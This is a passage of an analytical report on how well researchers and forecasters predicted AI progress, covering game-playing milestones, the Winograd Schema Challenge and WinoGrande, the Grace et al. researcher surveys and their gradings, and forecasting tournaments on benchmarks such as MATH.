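| Atari: beat testers on all games | 2026 (2016 survey) | Agent57 in 2020, but graders disagree | Too slow (ratio 0.4) if Agent57 counts |
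| Atari: beat novices after 20 minutes of practice | 2021 (2016 survey) | Unmet in February 2023 | Too fast (ratio above 1.3) |

The fairest test of the survey includes every game-playing task whose median date had passed when Levermore graded the forecasts: poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds and Atari with 20 minutes of practice. Only poker had been achieved. If the medians were fair and the results independent, one success or none out of four would happen about 31% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the researchers were biased. But it fits Levermore's broader finding that AI had progressed more slowly in games than researchers predicted, and more quickly in writing text and code.

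### Why limited practice and unfamiliar games were harder

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five improved by playing far more games than any person could. Engadget's *'Dota 2' veterans steamrolled by AI team in exhibition match* reports that OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota 2 against itself every day. Each day's play was more than four million times the 20 minutes allowed for an Atari game. Training shifts a network's weights only slightly at a time, and a win or loss gives little information about which of the thousands of moves before it were good. A laboratory with a fast simulator can make up for this by running many copies of the game at once, but not when practice is limited. A person starting a new Atari game already knows that ladders are for climbing and that falling is usually bad, while a program without that knowledge has to learn it by trial and error.

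The survey's median forecast was that it would take ten years for a program to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. Long practice at one game, such as StarCraft, doesn't help a network play a new one unless the skill transfers. Angry Birds is a milder case, because the rules stay the same but the levels are new.

Lack of interest also delayed some of these milestones. One reader of Levermore's analysis didn't see why Angry Birds should be difficult, since the inputs are simple and it is obvious whether a shot has worked. Levermore replied that the researchers had expected it to be easy, and that it was late mostly because no laboratory had seriously tried. StarCraft, by contrast, had famous professional players, and its publisher, Blizzard, worked with DeepMind on the project.

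But lack of interest is probably not the whole explanation. Levermore roughly estimated how the top laboratories would have done on four neglected tasks if they had attempted them a year before his grading. The tasks were Angry Birds, Atari with 20 minutes of practice, folding laundry, and Go with a human amount of practice. He gave only a 40–50% chance that the laboratories would have managed two of them, and he had little confidence in that estimate.

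## Winograd schemas and other commonsense language tests

Many laboratories competed on tests of language understanding. One of the best known, the Winograd Schema Challenge, asks programs to work out what a pronoun refers to. Its designers thought a program would need common sense to pass, meaning the everyday knowledge of objects and people that humans use without noticing. Within nine years programs were scoring about 90%. This counts as another case of experts underestimating AI only if somebody had predicted that it would take longer.

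### How a Winograd schema works

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. This is the standard example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Most readers don't notice that the pronoun is ambiguous. Such pairs are called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in his 1972 doctoral thesis. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation and can rely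 on jokes and evasions.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explained in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) why they expected shortcuts to fail. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so it can expect to score 50%. The only useful clue is the word that differs between the two sentences, and the designers rejected pairs in which that word alone gives away the answer. For example, they ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out a race car overtaking a school bus "because it was going so fast", since people often write about race cars and speed together.

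Levesque and colleagues called the remaining schemas "Google-proof". They thought a huge collection of text would probably not help much, because words such as "big" and "small" appear in much the same contexts. They expected the winning program to hold explicit knowledge about space, time, emotions and so on, though they allowed any method.

### From 58% to 90%

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in July 2016. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reported that when the organisers first tried out their questions on 21 people, the participants gave the intended answer 91% of the time. Four contestants entered six programs. The opening round had 60 pronoun questions taken mostly from books, which are easier to collect than true schemas because they don't have to come in pairs. The best entry, by Quan Liu of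 the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58%. According to the official page of *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers awarded no prize and did not hold the second round, so the entrants never attempted true schemas.

A score of 58% is 35 correct answers out of 60. On two-choice questions, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight, so even the winning score may have been due to chance.

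Researchers then tested new programs on 273 published schema sentences. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, list the scores.

| System | What it added | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | Numerical representations of words that include some commonsense facts | 52.8% |
| Knowledge hunting, 2018 | Searches the web for evidence for each answer | 57.1% |
| Trinh and Le, 2018 | Several language models trained on very large collections of text | 63.8% |
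| GPT-2, 2019 | A larger language model from OpenAI | 70.7% |
| BERT, 2019 | Extra training on pronoun problems written by students | 72.2% |
| RoBERTa, 2019 | The same extra training, on a model that had learned from more text for longer | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa, November 2019 | Extra training on about 40,000 problems written by crowd workers | 90.1% |
| People | | 92.1% or 96.5%, depending on the study |

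A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. Trinh and Le used one to solve schemas by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn. If the model gives a higher probability to "the trophy is too big" than to "the suitcase is too big", the program answers "the trophy", without needing any hand-written facts about size.

Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 90.1% in two steps. Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa received the same extra training on the students' problems, so RoBERTa's 11-point gain over BERT came from the better general model. Training on the crowd workers' problems added another 7 points. The test's designers had expected hand-written knowledge to matter most, but the largest gains came from training on more text, a resource they had tried to make useless.

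### The same story in other tests

Several other tests of language understanding appeared in 2018 and 2019. In SWAG, a model reads a description of a scene and picks which of four sentences is most likely to come next. HellaSwag is a harder version with longer passages. CommonsenseQA consists of five-choice questions about everyday concepts. GLUE averages scores from nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and SuperGLUE replaced most of those tasks with harder ones.

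| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Human score | Time until programs matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | About 70 | 87.1 | 14 months (June 2019) |
| SWAG | August 2018 | 59% | 88% | Within two points after 2 months (BERT, October 2018) |
| CommonsenseQA | November 2018 | 56% | 89% | 37 months (December 2021) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 20 months (December 2020) |
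| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 47% | 95.6% | Within half a point after 46 months (GPT-4, March 2023) |

GLUE included a version of the Winograd task that asked whether one sentence followed from another. At first, programs built on BERT did no better on it than always giving the most common answer. Some of the apparent difficulty came from this format, and after researchers turned the questions back into choices between two candidates for the pronoun, the best score reached 89.0% by June 2019.

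Models quickly solved SWAG because of a flaw in the test. A language model had written the wrong endings, and its writing differed subtly from a person's. BERT could still choose the right ending about three-quarters of the time when researchers hid the scene it continued.

### Adversarial filtering

Clues like these are annotation artefacts, patterns that test writers introduce by accident and that reveal the answer. Even the experts' Winograd schemas contained some. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees, so a program can find the answer by counting words. A later check found this weakness in 37 of the 273 sentences.

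Test makers responded with adversarial filtering, in which a program looks for questions that are too easy for machines and removes them. SWAG's creators had already used a form of it, and HellaSwag's used a stronger one, with BERT itself as the opponent. For WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions modelled on Winograd schemas, Sakaguchi and colleagues first paid crowd workers to write about 77,000 questions in pairs. Other workers checked them, and 53,000 survived. The filter, AFLite, then worked as follows:

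1. Train RoBERTa further on 6,000 of the questions and discard those questions.
2. Use this RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question inside the network.
3. Train 64 very simple classifiers to guess the answer from the embedding alone, each on a different random 10,000 questions.
4. Have each classifier guess the answers to the questions it did not train on.
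5. Score each question by the share of those guesses that were right.
6. Remove up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, as long as at least 75% of the guesses were right.
7. Repeat from step 3 until a round removes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 remain.

The filter found patterns that human checkers would probably miss. In one rejected pair, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak in one version and very strong in the other. A program can match the unflattering word "weak" to William, whom the sentence describes unfavourably, without knowing anything about climbing.

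After filtering, the WinoGrande dataset had about 12,300 questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test portion and BERT 64.9%, compared with 94.0% for people. When RoBERTa's extra training used only an earlier set of pronoun problems written by students, it scored 58.9%, although the same training had given it 83.1% on the original Winograd schemas. RoBERTa scored 50% when researchers let it see only the blank and the words next to it.

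Those figures probably overstate how much harder the task had become. The filter removed questions that RoBERTa's own embeddings made easy, so the remaining ones were bound to be hard for RoBERTa. It removed them regardless of whether they were easy because of an accidental clue or because the network had learned something relevant. Sakaguchi and colleagues could only judge which by inspecting examples, and the ones they published do seem to contain accidental clues.

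"WinoGrande: An Adversarial Winograd Schema Challenge at Scale" estimated from RoBERTa's learning curve that a program would need more than 118,000 training questions to reach the human score. Larger general models improved on RoBERTa's score without that many training questions. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing only a few examples.

### Had anyone forecast this?

In 2012 Levesque and colleagues described their challenge as "far beyond the current state of the art". They were right, and the results of the contest four years later supported their assessment. They designed the test to be hard, but did not name a year in which they expected programs to pass it or still be failing. Levesque, Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus do not seem to have named one in any of their recorded remarks.

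*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review whose authors include Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, acknowledges that machine learning on very large collections of text succeeded "in contrast to our expectations and predictions".

Some of their colleagues had been more sceptical of the test. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that it would inspire clever brute-force tricks but no progress on understanding. That April Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system that scored 72.2%. Both warnings were good, but neither included a date, so they can't be scored as forecasts.

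Metaculus users did make forecasts with dates. The earliest question, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Metaculus, 2016), opened five months after the contest, and forecasters gave a 33% chance of significant progress at the next one. The organisers planned another contest for 2018 but never held it, and the question resolved as ambiguous. A similar question, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, 2018), also resolved as ambiguous. Its median forecast of 88.7% was close to RoBERTa's 90.1%, but forecasters could update their answers until May 2020, six months after that result.

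SuperGLUE provides better evidence. In Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), 74 forecasters gave an 85% chance that a model would average at least 90. No model did in time, so the forecast overestimated the pace of progress, with a Brier score of 0.72. Google's T5 came close, reaching 88.9 in October 2019, but models took more than a year to gain the last point.

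Barnett (2020), in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, asked 37 forecasters a related question in August 2020. Their median was 11 March 2021, but a model matched the human score on 30 December 2020. Counting from 1 November, when forecasting closed, this took about 0.45 times as long as the median forecast. The miss was only ten weeks, though, and the date was just inside the middle half of the forecasters' distribution, which began on 26 December according to Metaculus. MetaculusOutlooks (2020), in *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14*, asked about the best score six months ahead. The forecast was 90.5 and the result was 90.4.

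These forecasts erred in both directions, and all were made after BERT, when steady improvement was already visible. Nobody seems to have registered a forecast before 2018 of when programs would reach 90% on Winograd schemas. The common impression that they reached that level far ahead of schedule may well match what researchers felt in 2016, but it can't be checked without a forecast from that time.

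### What the defeat showed

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge met two of its three goals. Its questions were easy for people to answer and easy to mark, but they did not adequately test common sense, because a program could pass without the knowledge that people use to answer them.

The review gives several reasons for the gap between what the test measured and what it was meant to measure. Good schemas were hard to write, and Davis managed only about three an hour, so the collection stayed small. It covered sizes, positions and social situations but had almost nothing on what one person believes about another's beliefs. The designers also decided not to ask programs to explain their answers, since nobody knew how to mark explanations. The review cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, in which the models performed significantly worse under stricter scoring and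 with controls for artefacts and for what the models had already seen in training.

Hofstadter and others had raised the same objection to the test years earlier, when programs could barely beat guessing, which suggests that its designers did not reject it only because machines had passed it. The evidence about what language models lack is weaker. Elazar and colleagues studied models that had trained specifically on such questions. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the results show nothing about models that had not, and they think language models that solve the existing schemas would likely solve new ones on other subjects.

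In a 2022 review they co-authored, Davis and Marcus still regarded commonsense reasoning as one of the major unsolved problems in AI. They pointed to nonsensical answers from language models and to robots with little grasp of their surroundings. These examples come from systems of that time or earlier, so they can't show what later models understand. The review also expresses doubt that any set of short, uniform questions could show this. It recommends longer tasks, such as reading a document and answering open questions about it, even though they are harder to mark.

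Researchers were still using WinoGrande in 2025. The best score listed in *WinoWhat* (2025) is still GPT-4's 87.5%, compared with 94% for people. Google's smaller Gemma 2 27B scored 83.7%. The gap between models and people is hard to interpret because Kocijan and colleagues found many of the crowd workers' questions flawed. It also matters to forecasters, because a Metaculus question about when "weakly general" AI will arrive, reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), requires a score of at least 90% on a test like WinoGrande.

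*WinoWhat* paraphrased the 1,267 WinoGrande questions whose answers are public, and every model scored lower on the new versions. To check whether the models had memorised the originals, the researchers searched the models' training text for the questions and found that memorisation had made little difference.

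## Researcher surveys of when AI would manage particular tasks

The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge did not predict when AI would pass it. In the two months before the challenge's only contest, 352 machine learning researchers forecast when AI would manage 32 other tasks, including translation, school essays and pop songs. Later surveys repeated the questions in nearly the same words, so readers can compare these forecasts with what happened and with the forecasts researchers gave a few years later.

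Survey respondents estimate when a well-resourced laboratory could get AI to do a task, whether or not any laboratory tries. Graders see only public results, so they tend to mark tasks as unmet for too long, which makes the forecast dates look earlier, relative to actual progress, than they were.

### How the surveys work

In 2016, Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before to take a survey, and 21% responded. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so only 24 to 52 people judged any one task. Half of the questions asked how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half asked how likely a task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

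The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, rising from zero towards 100% over time. They averaged the curves for each task and read off the year in which the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the curve-fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

Researchers' forecasts shouldn't depend on whether they are asked for dates or probabilities, but they often do. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a song good enough for the US Top 40 gave a median of ten years. Those asked for the probability within ten years put it at only 27.5%. Levermore compared ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two. The survey team doesn't know which wording is more accurate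 and gives both equal weight.

Most tasks have two published medians, one from the date question alone and one from both questions combined. For a high-school history essay, these are 7 years and 9.6 years, a large enough difference to change how the forecast is judged.

| Round | Survey date | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences |
| 2019 | Late 2019 | Machine learning researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016 |
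| 2022 | Summer 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six |

Katja Grace led every round except the one in 2019, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2022 round repeated the 32 tasks from 2016. The 2023 round added seven more and gave each task to about 250 people, far more than in 2016.

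In the 2016 sample, 82% worked in academia. Nonrespondents had more citations on average than respondents and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6), but the two groups came from much the same regions. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who expect a lot from their field, which would make forecasts too early. Later samples may be biased the other way. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 round, says the survey team thinks that round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team samples from. These researchers are often the first to know what new systems can do.

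### Two gradings of the 2016 forecasts

Levermore graded the date answers in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. His Brier score for the median forecasts was 0.21, and the calculation is simple enough to repeat. He rounded each forecast to the nearest percentage the researchers had given a date for, usually downwards. If a task had a 10% date of 2021 and a 50% date of 2026, for example, he treated it as having a 10% chance. That left 24 tasks at 10%, of which six had happened, seven tasks at 50%, and poker at 90%, which had happened:

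(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

Over 70% of the penalty comes from six tasks that AI managed despite a 10% forecast. These were making a video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining a program's moves in a game. The median forecast for each was ten years, and AI managed all six in under seven.

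Even so, shifting all the forecasts earlier or all of them later would have made the score worse. Dates 1.2 times sooner would have scored 0.24, and dates 1.5 times sooner 0.29. The corresponding scores for later dates are 0.25 and 0.27. Levermore concluded that the researchers had been "in general pretty accurate" about the pace of progress.

The researchers were less accurate about which tasks AI would manage first. Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random and got a worse score, 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. But a random shuffle is a weak baseline. A forecaster who expected nine successes and knew nothing else would have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore's rounding slightly worsened the researchers' score, so they probably had some skill at ranking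 the tasks, but not much.

The writer Scott Alexander graded the same answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, comparing each median date with the year he thought AI first managed the task. He reported that six tasks came earlier than forecast and six came later, and found it hard to conclude anything other than "just right". His table, however, contains six early tasks and seven or eight late ones, depending on whether a half-year delay counts as late.

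This tally is incomplete because some forecasts had not yet come due. All six tasks that AI managed early had a median forecast of 2026, as did nine tasks it had not yet managed, none of which could count as late in 2023. The late tasks, such as Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry folding, all had short forecasts. The even split therefore consists of long forecasts whose dates were too late and short forecasts whose dates were too early.

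### Where the two graders disagree

Their lists of completed tasks differ on only one of the 32, the school essay. But the two had discussed the tasks online before Alexander published, and each had changed his mind about some of them after hearing the other's reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the grades they share were also close calls.

One task was a history essay, at high-school level, that would earn high marks and that plagiarism software would not flag. Alexander thought this was an obvious use of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and marked the task as met in 2023. Levermore marked it as unmet. He expected that somebody would have publicised a ChatGPT essay that earned top marks, and he had found a teacher who gave two ChatGPT essays no more than 9 out of 20. He later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could probably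 do the task, but it came out too late for his grading. Counting the essay task as met would have raised his count to 11 and the researchers' Brier score to 0.24.

Alexander was impressed that the researchers had named the right year for the essay seven years in advance. The median from the date question was indeed 2023, but the combined median was early 2026. Measured against the combined median, a success in 2023 means the forecast was too slow, with a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 0.7.

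For translation, a program had to do about as well as a bilingual person with no training as a translator, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Alexander first counted this as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI. Alexander then changed his judgment to "unmet", but remained unsure. The median answer to the date question was mid-2023, only a few months after Levermore's cutoff, so a small change in either the standard or the date would reverse the verdict.

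The speech task was to transcribe a variety of accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person can. OpenAI had reported that its Whisper program came very close to matching professional transcribers on English. Levermore marked the task as met, reasoning that a typical person does worse than a professional. A reader who tried Whisper on a noisy recording thought a typical person would have done better.

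Whether AI has met the Python task depends on the meaning of "given". The system had to write code for a simple method such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Language models such as OpenAI's Codex had seen quicksort programs many times in training. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the surveys, thought this ruled them out. Levermore thought "given" referred to the request, not the training, and marked the task as met. Stein-Perlman's reading seems closer to the question's purpose, since a program that has seen thousands of copies of quicksort is hardly working it out from examples.

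The weakest of the ten successes is explaining game moves. The program had to explain a machine's choices in any computer game that machines play well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". Levermore played some Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. He also asked it to imagine watching a program play an Atari game, and it clearly described what it imagined. The question required only that an explanation feel complete, so it could qualify without giving the real reason for the move.

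Levermore's range of 7 to 15 successes allows for doubt about whether some tasks, such as the Python and explanation tasks, were met. If those two were not, they would no longer be among the six surprises that account for most of the researchers' Brier score.

### The 2022 survey

The 2022 survey put the same 32 questions to a new group of researchers, only 45 of whom had answered in 2016. Alexander found that nine tasks had come earlier than their median forecast, and none had come late or on time. Eight of the nine came before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance. He describes these eight as falling outside a 90% interval, but the range between the 10% and 90% dates holds only 80% of the probability.

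AI had already managed three of the nine tasks by the time the survey went out. The poker program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for winning at poker was 2027. Alexander dates both the grouping of unfamiliar images and the Python task to 2021, but the researchers' median forecast for each was 2025. The survey team had kept these tasks to match the 2016 list.

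Respondents may have assumed that AI couldn't yet do any task on the list, though a few did answer zero years. But the survey closed about three months before ChatGPT appeared, and Alexander and the other judges he consulted thought ChatGPT could do five more of the tasks.

| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Alexander's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
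| Answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |

The researchers expected these tasks to take four to ten years, but they took about three months, less than 7% of the forecast time in every case. The 2022 group always gave a later date than the 2016 group had. For unresolved questions, the forecast date moved six years later in the six years between the surveys.

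Across all 32 tasks, the median forecast date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. Alexander suggests that many respondents gave whatever waiting time sounded reasonable, regardless of the year in which they were asked. He also found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which the researchers expected AI to manage the tasks and the order in which it did.

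Alexander's count of nine forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast needs two corrections. Alexander was writing in 2023, when the earliest median in the 2022 survey, for Angry Birds, was still a year away, so no forecast could yet have looked too fast. The errors were also not independent, since five of them came from a single product and so show one large surprise about language models.

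The 10% dates are a better test, because an early arrival counts against them immediately. If the researchers had judged those dates well, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever arrive before them, but eight did within a year. Even excluding the three tasks that were already complete, at least five of the other 29 beat their 10% dates, and most of those dates were still years away. This is evidence that the 2022 forecasts for language tasks were too slow.

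People who put any of the three completed tasks five years in the future either didn't know where the field stood or read the question more strictly than the graders did, which is a different problem from misjudging the speed of progress. A strict reading could explain the Python answers, since Stein-Perlman read that task strictly too. It is a poor explanation for the poker answers, because a program had already beaten a past World Series champion.

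Alexander graded the video and transcription tasks inconsistently. His 2016 table lists them as completed in 2021 and 2022, but his 2022 table lists them as still open, with median forecasts of 2027. If he had counted them as completed in both, the 2022 survey would have eleven tasks completed early instead of nine.

### The 2016 list in late 2026

Both gradings date from 2023. The number of tasks they marked as achieved is a minimum for any later count, because AI may since have managed several of the tasks they marked as not achieved. The table gives the 2016 median from the date question, the combined median and the 2022 median for the main mathematics, writing, music, speech and coding tasks.

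| Task | 2016, dates only | 2016, combined | 2022 | Verdict on the 2016 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | Probably too slow |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2059 | 2037 | Undecided |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2049 | 2032 | Undecided |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | Undecided |
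| Produce a song that passes for a named artist's | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Undecided |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 | Undecided |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2025 | 2027 | Undecided |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 | Too slow, if Whisper counts |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | On time or too slow |
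| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | Too slow, if Codex counts |

The Putnam forecast is probably the largest error in the survey. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes a conclusion from the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly review of the field, that leading models "meet or exceed human capabilities" in competition mathematics. This conclusion is not specific to the Putnam, and "human capabilities" is a lower bar than the best entrants. But the Putnam is a well-known mathematics competition whose questions have known solutions, so it seems unlikely to be an exception. If a system has matched the best entrants by now, the ratio is below 0.3. The researchers had given the task only a 10% chance by 2031, so the success would fall well outside their range.

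Researchers had mostly corrected this by 2022, when their median forecast for the Putnam was 2027. That seems to have been about right, though the same group was badly wrong about ChatGPT's tasks. Between 2016 and 2022, they moved their forecasts 29 years earlier for the theorem task and 14 years earlier for the bestseller, but moved most others later.

The theorem task is much harder to settle than the Putnam. A system has to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously", the results have to be publishable in top journals, and the system has to come up with the theorems itself. One brilliant proof would not be enough, nor would proving a conjecture that a mathematician had chosen. Journals also take months or years to decide what they will publish. The 2016 researchers gave this a 10% chance by 2026, so success around now would be surprising but not astonishing, though its ratio of 0.2 would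 be even lower than the Putnam's. If the task remains unmet, the forecast can't be judged until 2066, or 2059 on the combined figure.

The song and novel tasks are hard to grade because they ask for work "good enough" to reach the Top 40 or a bestseller list, which also depends on promotion, the fame of the artist or author, and luck. A song might chart because of the novelty of being made by a machine, while one that never charted might have been good enough with a record company behind it. Imitating a particular artist is easier to check, because researchers can test whether experienced listeners can tell real songs from artificial ones. The date question's median was mid-2026 for both song tasks and 2046 for the novel, so the song forecasts are already either too slow or too fast, depending on which evidence a grader accepts.

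Translation and reading aloud are undecided because both graders marked them as unmet in early 2023, before the combined median forecasts of 2024 and 2025. The forecasts were right if AI reached the standard in the year or two after the grading, and too early if it took longer. Graders could check by repeating the human comparison that sets the standard for each task. For translation, they would need to test several difficult languages, since the survey named Czech, Chinese and Arabic, and compare AI with ordinary bilingual people instead of professionals. For reading aloud, an expert listener would have to be unable to tell the AI's recording from a voice actor's.

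### The tasks added in 2023

Researchers' forecasts began to move earlier in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, of the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones. The dates moved one year earlier on average, and since a year had also passed, the average expected wait shortened by about two years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys.

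A shift of one year is small compared with errors of four to ten years. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents to the 2019 survey had also expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group. The 2022 group then gave later dates for most milestones, so the researchers' forecasts did not move steadily in one direction.

The seven new tasks mostly concern software and research. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment processing website from scratch, and the same for downloading a language model and training it further without help. Their median forecasts were 12 years (2035) for a system to replicate a high-quality machine learning paper and 19 years (2042) for one to research and write such a paper.

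Early tests of research agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, have had mixed results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of such tests, reports that the best agent of early 2025 scored 21% on PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine learning papers from scratch. On a smaller set of the same papers, an agent scored 27% and people scored 41%. In a six-day study in 2026, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams working on open problems. It did a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers because neither made real progress. A repeat of one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

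These results are consistent with AI not yet having managed the task, but they do not show whether the forecasts are accurate, because the forecast dates are still years away. The tests also used only a few problems, and newer models than those tested already exist.

Grace's fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The survey team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, from which it excluded those of people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports the researchers' views of risk and notes that their median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042, but it gives no dates for individual tasks. The delay also limits the survey's usefulness for short-term forecasts, because the answers were more than 18 months old when published, and the predicted date for any task expected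 within a year or so had already passed.

### Counting only the dates that have passed

The ten-year mark for the 2016 survey passed in mid-2026, which allows a fairer test of its forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that 20 of the 32 tasks had combined median forecasts of ten years or less. If those medians were well calibrated, AI should have managed about ten of the 20 tasks by their median dates.

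By Alexander's grading, AI managed nine of the tasks by the forecast date or within a few months of it: poker, the essay, the Python code, transcription, sorting, grouping images and the three question-answering tasks. The count rises to ten if Agent57's results on 57 Atari games count as all Atari games. AI missed the date for at least four tasks: StarCraft, Angry Birds, the Atari games with 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry. Graders marked the remaining six as unmet in 2023, but the combined median forecasts for these tasks fell between 2024 and 2026: translation, telephone banking, recognising an object from one picture, reading aloud, translating speech after learning a language from subtitled films, and assembling LEGO.

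If AI managed none of the six in time, the count is nine or ten out of 20, almost exactly what fair medians would produce. If it managed all of them except LEGO, and Atari also counts, the count is 15 out of 20. Fair medians would produce a count that high only about 2% of the time if the tasks were independent, but they are not, since one good language model can complete several at once. The 2016 forecasts as a whole were therefore somewhere between fair and somewhat too slow, depending on the standard used to grade five tasks about language, speech and images.

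The pattern across tasks is clearer than the total. The researchers predicted dates that were too late for open-ended questions, transcription and probably the Putnam, and too early for StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry. Levermore's comparison of areas found the same split in 2023.

Only six of the 2022 survey's median dates had passed by October 2026. AI managed four of those tasks early: grouping images, the Python code, the essay and factual questions. It has no known success at StarCraft, due in 2025, or Angry Birds, due in 2024. The image and Python tasks were already complete when the survey went out, so only four of the six were real forecasts, two of them too late and two too early. This is much milder than Alexander's count of nine to none, although it leaves out the tasks that ChatGPT completed years ahead of their dates. Sixteen more of the 2022 medians, half the list, fall in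 2027.

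## Forecasting tournaments on mathematics and reasoning tests

The surveys asked researchers when AI would manage a task. From August 2021, two contests instead rewarded forecasters for accurately predicting the best AI system's score on a given benchmark by a given date. These questions resolved on that date whatever happened, so they avoided the surprisingly-early bias. The forecasts also show how sure the forecasters were, because each forecaster spread their probability over the possible scores.

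Suppose two people both have a median forecast of 57% for some test, and the result is 68%. One had put 90% of the probability between 52% and 62%, and the other had put it between 40% and 75%. Both medians were 11 points too low, but only the first person had nearly ruled out such a result. The result's percentile, which is the share of the probability a forecaster had placed below the actual score, captures this difference. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, results over many questions are spread evenly across the percentiles, and only about one in twenty lands above the 95th.

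### MATH and MMLU

The MATH benchmark consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The system has to write its own answer, and the contest rules barred calculators. An example invented for this report is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3?" The answer is 33, and a system that replies 34 gets no credit, however good its reasoning.

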